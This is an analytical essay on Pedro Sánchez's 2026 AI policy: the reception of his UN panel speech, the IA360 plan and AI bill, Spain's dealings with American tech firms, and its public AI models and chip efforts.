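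Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments from the global South to influence AI governance. Others found the debate abstract and couldn't tell what would come next. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the Dialogue's next meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The General Assembly has not yet provided for a third session. The Panel's members serve until February 2029, so unless governments extend the Dialogue's mandate, the scientists will still be writing reports after the forum for discussing them has closed.

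## How the speech was received and what Spain did next

Sánchez told the Panel it was a shame that the meeting would probably not be the top story that day or the next. He was probably right, although the evidence is thin. The easiest accounts of the speech to find come from his own government, which published a transcript, a translation and a press summary. Direct reactions from opposition parties, technology companies, American officials or AI researchers are scarce. There may have been others that were never written down, because Spanish politicians often answer each other on the radio or in the corridors of Congress.

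Several apparent reactions to the speech were about something else. The United States voted against the Panel in February, two months before Sánchez spoke. Also in February, Musk and Durov attacked him over his plan to keep under-16s off social media. The autumn headlines about "tecno-oligarcas" were about a new government plan and a trip to the United States.

The February plan also suggests why the Madrid speech got so little attention. Under the plan, the platforms would have lost users and their executives could have been prosecuted, so their owners had a reason to respond. Spain's parties had to take a position too. The conservative People's Party (PP), the largest opposition party, said it had proposed a similar age limit itself, while the far-right Vox accused the government of wanting to silence its critics. In Madrid, Sánchez criticized a handful of companies without naming them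 and announced no law, so no one had much to respond to.

### The political setting

Sánchez gave the speech days after meeting other progressive leaders in Barcelona, and during a long quarrel with Donald Trump. In October 2025, Trump suggested that NATO should perhaps expel Spain for spending too little on defence. In March 2026, he threatened to cut off trade after Sánchez refused to let American forces use bases in Spain for the war on Iran. Trump is unpopular in Spain, and the owners of several powerful American companies sat near him at his inauguration, so a Spanish prime minister risks little at home by criticising such companies.

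Sánchez was also in trouble at home. The Supreme Court had scheduled his former transport minister, José Luis Ábalos, to stand trial that April over contracts for pandemic face masks. Ábalos denied the charges. By late September, a judge had sent the prime minister's wife, Begoña Gómez, to a jury trial for alleged influence peddling and misuse of public funds. She and Sánchez deny that she did anything wrong.

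The clearest published argument that Sánchez uses AI to change the subject came in September. Barquin (2026), in *Sánchez se refugia ahora en la IA* ("Sánchez now takes refuge in AI"), wrote that he had found a new area in which to promote his political message. Her newspaper, the right-wing Libertad Digital, had accused him the day before of running away from Ceuta to talk about multilateralism in New York. Ceuta is a Spanish city on the North African coast, and the government estimated that week that more than 3,000 migrants were still on its streets.

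The accusation about the trip is weak, because the UN General Assembly opens every September and most heads of government go. But Sánchez chose to launch a national AI plan on the day he left, which helped him talk about something other than Ceuta.

*Sánchez se vuelca en EEUU contra los tecno-oligarcas* (Muñoz, 2026), in the left-leaning newspaper Público, took the sympathetic view, presenting the trip as a contribution to an existing debate about AI's dangers. Sánchez's record partly supports this. Spain set up its AI supervisory agency in 2023 and led the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act that December, before the case involving Ábalos became public in February 2024, so his interest in regulating AI is older than the scandals. But his harshest language about the companies, the attacks on a "tech caste", began only in January 2025, when judges were already investigating Ábalos and Gómez.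 This timing doesn't affect whether his claims about the companies are true.

### The IA360 plan

Sánchez launched the plan, IA360 (IA is the Spanish abbreviation for AI), at La Moncloa on 21 September. La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez anuncia el Plan IA360 y promueve un acuerdo de país* (2026) describes it as a roadmap of concrete actions for the next 12 months, so it should run until September 2027. Euronews' *Sánchez planta cara a los "tecno-oligarcas" con un plan* (2026) summarises it as more supervision, aid for small firms and changes in education.

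The government will create a 600 million euro "AI voucher" to help small firms and self-employed people adopt the technology, according to Europa Press' *Sánchez anuncia un bono de 600 millones* (2026). Spain has about 3.4 million self-employed workers. If they alone shared the money equally, each would get about 175 euros, enough for roughly nine months of a chatbot subscription at 20 euros a month. The government presumably expects far fewer people to apply. Vouchers of 2,000 euros each, for example, would reach 300,000 businesses.

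The voucher could also send Spanish public money to the companies Sánchez criticises. In the Mexican figures, OpenAI received about 75% of what companies spent on AI tools. If Spanish firms spent the whole voucher the same way, OpenAI would get about 450 million euros. The real amount would probably be much lower if the government follows its earlier Kit Digital programme, which paid approved local suppliers to install software and train staff. Those suppliers would keep part of the money, but many would still install an American product.

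More supervision depends largely on a bill that the government had presented on 26 May. According to slides from La Moncloa (2026), the Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, would be the "árbitro" (referee) among several authorities. The data protection agency would deal with prohibited systems and with uses such as migration and identification. The Bank of Spain and the stock market and insurance regulators would cover finance. Spain needs a division of labour like this because the EU's AI Act leaves much of its enforcement to national authorities.

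The bill would also cover the government's own use of AI. Each ministry would have an AI delegate to start projects, train staff and check that the ministry follows the standards, and the central government would draw up an inventory of the AI it uses. The delegate's duties to promote AI projects and to ensure they comply can conflict. The inventory looks more useful, because citizens need to know a system exists before they can challenge it.

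Spain has a poor record on algorithmic transparency. In 2018, the civic group Civio asked for the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills, after finding that it rejected eligible applicants. The government refused and fought the case through the courts until the Supreme Court ruled for Civio in September 2025. BOSCO follows fixed rules and isn't AI in the sense of this debate, but the government was keeping its code secret while asking social networks to make their algorithms transparent.

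Sánchez also promised stricter conditions for data centres. He wanted them to meet demanding environmental and energy standards, according to *Presidente español, Pedro Sánchez dice que el sector de la IA no* (2026), a Reuters report in La República. The government was already preparing a decree on the subject.

### Sánchez's case for the plan

Sánchez criticized the companies more bluntly at the launch than he had in April. According to Barquin, he accused "magnates" of monopolistic and abusive practices and said that the incentives of the few who control the industry would "never" match the general interest. He also called AI racing ahead in very few hands "the perfect cocktail" for misuse, Navarro (2026) reported in *Sánchez pide un contrato social para la IA y advierte* for the public broadcaster RTVE.

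This is hard to reconcile with what he told the Panel. In April, he had said that regulation could hardly steer AI without the agreement of companies, but in September he said he didn't trust self-regulation and that it "doesn't work". Someone can hold both views, but if companies' incentives never match the public's, a government should expect companies to cooperate only when the law or the market gives them a reason to.

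"Never" also goes too far. A company that sells AI to hospitals loses customers if its product gives dangerous advice, so both the company and the patients have an interest in avoiding that error. The conflict is sharper when the product harms someone who isn't the customer, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's software. Rules matter most in such cases, and Sánchez would have had a stronger argument if he had distinguished them from cases where the company's interests overlap with the public's.

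### The speeches in New York and at Harvard

On 22 September, Sánchez spoke at a forum on protecting children in the age of AI, which French president Emmanuel Macron had organised alongside the General Assembly. Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese also took part. Sánchez called for a global alliance for responsible AI and told the tech oligarchs "Por encima de su negocio, están nuestros hijos" ("Our children come before your business"), according to *Sánchez reclama una alianza global para una IA responsable* (Mosos Franco, 2026).

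An alliance is easier to build than the universal rules Sánchez had asked for in Madrid, because its members can start without the countries that object. Child protection also makes such an alliance easier to join, because a government can support an age limit for social media whatever it thinks about who owns the world's AI chips. Australia has required large social networks to keep out under-16s since December 2025, and Spain and France have wanted similar limits. But an age limit does not reduce the concentration of computing power that Sánchez described to the Panel.

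Two days later, he spoke at the John F. Kennedy Jr. Forum at Harvard University. He warned of algorithms made to "esclavizarnos" ("enslave us") and told the audience not to let the algorithms' owners blind them with their money, according to Europa Press' *Sánchez carga contra algoritmos hechos para "esclavizarnos" y sus propietarios* (2026). Enslavement is an even stronger historical comparison than colonialism, and the same objection applies. Spain ended slavery in Cuba only in 1886. A user who scrolls for longer than intended has a complaint against the app's designers, but can put the phone down, unlike an enslaved person, who was not free to leave.

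The appeal about money suited an audience of students, some of whom technology companies will try to hire. But the students asked him about corruption, Venezuela, the hacking of his phone and José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, the previous Socialist prime minister, according to *Sánchez responde sobre corrupción, Pegasus y Zapatero a estudiantes de Harvard* (Álvarez Patilla, 2026).

Sánchez's April speech did not mention Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, though it would have given him better evidence about foreign technology than most of what he used. In May 2022, the Spanish government disclosed that someone had used Pegasus to infect Sánchez's phone a year earlier and extract 2.6 gigabytes of data. A Spanish judge tried to question NSO's chief executive but shelved the case after getting no cooperation from Israel.

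### The October talks and the Madrid manifesto

Sánchez wanted a "great national agreement" on AI and planned to call in unions and employers in October (Muñoz, 2026, *Sánchez convocará a sindicatos y empresarios en octubre*). Spain's business minister had described the idea a few weeks earlier, on 3 September, as a "new social contract" that would cover the distribution of AI's benefits as well as risks to jobs, data, cybersecurity and sovereignty (Borak, 2026, *Spain seeks national AI pact with employers, unions*).

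Spain has some experience with this method. In 2021, unions and employers agreed on a law that classed food delivery riders as employees and gave workers' representatives at all companies, not only delivery platforms, the right to know how algorithms affect working conditions and hiring. Glovo, the Spanish market leader, kept using self-employed riders and announced only in December 2024 that it would stop. A social contract on AI would also face noncompliance if it set duties without inspectors to enforce them.

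Employers and unions can settle questions such as how much notice workers get before an AI system takes over their tasks, or who pays for retraining, but they have no influence over how an American company trains its models. In that respect, the talks were a retreat from the ambitions of the April speech to matters Spain could decide by itself.

On 8 October, the government's international advisory council on AI issued what became known as the Madrid manifesto. Público's *Expertos internacionales respaldan la regulación de la IA frente a los tecno-oligarcas* (2026), which carried a report by the news agency EFE, says the council stressed the importance of ethical and transparent AI centred on human rights. That summary is much milder than the headline, which describes the experts as backing regulation "against the tech oligarchs". The phrase may have come from the newspaper or from López,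 the minister.

The manifesto is some evidence that specialists outside Spain approve of the government's general approach, but the evidence is weaker because the council advises that government. The manifesto also adds little to UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, which already included calls for transparency and respect for human rights.

### What Spain had carried out by December

By early October, Spanish politics had turned to a vote on 29 November, apparently a general election. Público was writing about a "precampaign" by the PP's leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, and about the left's hope that a general strike over housing would help it mobilise on that day. The date matters for IA360 because the government must dissolve parliament 54 days before a general election, which would have been 6 October, and bills not passed by then lapse. After the vote, the outgoing cabinet stays on as a caretaker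 and can't send new bills to parliament until a new prime minister takes office.

An election on that date would therefore have caused the AI bill to lapse unless parliament had passed it in just over four months, including the summer break. The next government could present the bill again, and would also be left with about ten of the plan's 12 months.

The table gives the latest stage that government or press accounts clearly confirm for each measure. Money that has been announced may not have been paid out.

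| Measure | Amount | Last confirmed stage |
|---|---|---|
| Bill on the good use and governance of AI | None given | The government presented it on 26 May |
| Support for companies adopting AI | €180 million | López announced it on 31 August |
| AI voucher for small firms and the self-employed | €600 million | Sánchez announced it on 21 September |
| More equipment for a chip centre in Málaga | €267 million | López announced it by 21 September |
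| Talks with unions and employers | None given | Sánchez planned them for October |
| Decree on data centres | None given | The government expected to approve it in October |
| Advisory council's manifesto | None | The council issued it on 8 October |

The figure of 180 million euros comes from Europa Press' *El Gobierno reparte 180 millones para acelerar la implantación de la IA* (2026), and the funding predates IA360 by three weeks. Europa Press' *El Gobierno prevé aprobar este mes el nuevo real decreto* (2026) gave the timetable for the data centre decree. The cabinet can approve a decree of this kind without a vote in parliament, so the decree had a better chance than the AI bill of surviving an election.

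On this evidence, the manifesto is the only item clearly finished, and it is not binding. Less than three months is too soon to call the plan a failure. But Sánchez made most of his case against the companies before he had a plan, and someone else may have to carry the plan out.

Money could also be a problem. Spain entered 2026 still using its 2023 budget because the government couldn't get a new one through parliament. It had paid for much of its AI strategy with EU recovery funds, but countries had to meet their last targets for that money by 31 August 2026, so later programmes need another source.

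### American data centres and public contracts

The American technology companies Sánchez was attacking were planning to build in Spain on a scale no Spanish company could match. In May 2024, Amazon announced it would invest 15.7 billion euros in data centres in the northeastern region of Aragón over about ten years. Microsoft plans to spend about 6.7 billion euros there. Oracle promised more than a billion dollars for cloud services in Madrid, and Meta planned a data centre costing about 750 million euros in Talavera de la Reina, southwest of the capital.

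Together, these plans total roughly 24 billion euros, while Spain's national AI strategy has received more than 1.5 billion euros since 2020, according to the digital ministry's website, digital.gob.es (2026). The companies' plans run over longer periods and include operating costs as well as buildings, so the gap in yearly investment is probably smaller than sixteen to one, though it is still very large.

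The national government welcomed some of this investment. In February 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, met Sánchez and announced that the company would invest $2.1 billion in AI and cloud infrastructure in Spain over two years. The regions had their own reasons to want the projects, whichever party governed them, and a PP government in Aragón had eagerly courted Amazon.

New American data centres in Spain would raise the European Union's 5% share of AI compute, which Sánchez had complained about. But Europe could double that share by hosting more Amazon and Microsoft servers without becoming less dependent on either company, because they would still own the machines. Spain would gain construction jobs, some tax revenue and physical access for its inspectors, which would help the government enforce rules.

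The environmental impact stays in Spain too. Amazon's three newest sites in Aragón are licensed to use about 756,000 cubic metres of water a year, roughly enough to irrigate 233 hectares of maize. Farming in the region uses far more, but Aragón has suffered serious droughts. Strict standards for data centres would let Spain influence this part of the AI industry without waiting for the UN.

Spain's public contracts with American companies are harder to total. Authorities publish contracts one at a time, and a Spanish reseller or consultancy often signs the contract for American software. A search for Microsoft's name would therefore miss much of what the state spends on the company's products.

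The most awkward known contract is with Palantir, an American data analysis company. Its co-founder and chairman is Peter Thiel, whom Sánchez singled out at Davos in January 2025 as an enemy of democracy. In 2023, Spain's Ministry of Defence gave Palantir a 16.5 million euro contract for military intelligence software. The sum is small for a defence ministry, but the software handles some of the state's most sensitive information, which makes the supplier hard to replace.

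IBM helped with the government's AI strategy. In April 2024, IBM and the government signed a memorandum at La Moncloa with Sánchez present, according to Newsbook (2024). It covered national strategies for responsible generative AI, new materials for semiconductors, and AI for supercomputing. A memorandum is weaker than a contract, and IBM isn't one of the companies that dominate generative AI. But the ceremony shows that Sánchez was happy to have an American company help shape Spanish AI policy nine months before he began talking about a tech caste.

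Spain can reduce its dependence on American suppliers by buying from Chinese ones, but this can strain relations with the United States and make Spain dependent on China instead. In July 2025, it emerged that Spain had bought equipment worth 12.3 million euros from the Chinese company Huawei to store court-approved wiretaps. The heads of the US congressional intelligence committees asked Washington to review what intelligence it shared with Madrid. The Spanish government answered that the system was isolated and secure, but that August it cancelled a separate contract of about 10 million euros for Huawei equipment in the national research network, citing strategic autonomy.

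### Spain's own models and chips

The government says it is building an alternative. In an August 2026 overview on digital.gob.es (2026), it calls AI a "state policy" for strengthening digital sovereignty and claims that Spain already has a solid base. It acknowledges that Spain still has to turn that base into economic growth and better public services.

ALIA, a family of public language models for Spanish and the country's co-official languages, is the best-known part of this base. Sánchez presented it on 20 January 2025, the day he first attacked the tech caste. The initial investment was 10.1 million euros, according to El Periódico de Ceuta. Private investors put about that much into American AI companies every 20 minutes, on average, in 2025.

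ALIA is open, so anyone can inspect and adapt it, and it is a sensible response to the bias towards English in commercial models. It doesn't compete with the most capable American or Chinese models, which would be an unrealistic expectation with 10 million euros.

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained ALIA on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer that Spain, the EU, Portugal and Turkey funded. Its AI section has 4,480 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for other sites, that is about 5% of the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger and well under 1% of Colossus 2. Spain's independent model therefore depends on chips that an American company designs and a Taiwanese factory makes.

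Spain has also tried to reduce that dependence, with less success. In 2022, the government approved a plan to spend 12.25 billion euros on semiconductors by 2027. A year later, the American chip company Broadcom announced a plant in Spain that could have cost a billion dollars, but its talks with the government failed and it dropped the project in 2025. The plan's main hope is now a research centre in Málaga run with imec, a Belgian institute. López announced the extra 267 million euros for its equipment, according to El Español's *Pedro Sánchez busca impulsar un nuevo contrato social para la IA* (2026). A research centre can develop chipmaking methods and train engineers, but it doesn't produce chips in large numbers.

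The state has also bought shares in companies. In 2024, it finished buying 10% of Telefónica, the country's largest telecommunications company, for about 2.3 billion euros, after a Saudi company had acquired a stake. That is more than the national AI strategy has received. Yet some of the cloud services Telefónica sells come from Microsoft, Google and Oracle, so customers who buy them still rely on American technology.

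In 2025, a state technology fund invested 67 million euros in Multiverse Computing, which makes AI models smaller and cheaper to run. Its co-founder Román Orús sits on the Panel. Questions about the Panel's independence should cover members whose companies have state funding as well as those who work for Google or Microsoft, though the investment doesn't show that Orús takes positions to suit the government.

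Spain spends much less on supporting UN work on AI than on any of these investments. It made a voluntary contribution of 3 million euros in 2025, according to digital.gob.es (2026), less than a third of the first budget for ALIA.

### The charge of inconsistency

These figures leave Sánchez open to the charge that his government is helping the colonialism he condemns. He calls the companies an oligarchy that serves only itself, but his ministries buy their software, his government welcomes their data centres, and his AI voucher may bring them new customers.

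The government answers that it opposes a certain kind of AI, rather than AI or American business as such. López said in August that the question is no longer "AI yes or AI no, but what AI", according to digital.gob.es. Sánchez told the Panel in April that Europe's rules were not there to stop innovation and that he wanted an alliance with companies. On this view, a country can let Amazon build data centres and still tax it, inspect it and punish it if it breaks the law. Spain has had a 3% tax on large companies' digital services since 2021 and has kept it despite Trump's threats.

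The defence works for technology that Spain can't get elsewhere. Refusing Nvidia's chips would leave the Barcelona Supercomputing Center without a comparable way to train ALIA, and it wouldn't make Spaniards any freer. It is prudent to keep buying what you depend on while you look for other suppliers. Doing so is also consistent with complaining about dependence, because people don't complain about depending on things they can easily do without.

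The answer is less convincing where the state has a choice. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 government mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in 2025 and is also replacing Microsoft's office programs. The change caused delays and annoyed some staff, but Schleswig-Holstein was able to make it with a fraction of Spain's resources. Sánchez could order a similar change in his own ministries without a treaty, the companies' agreement or a seat at the United Nations.
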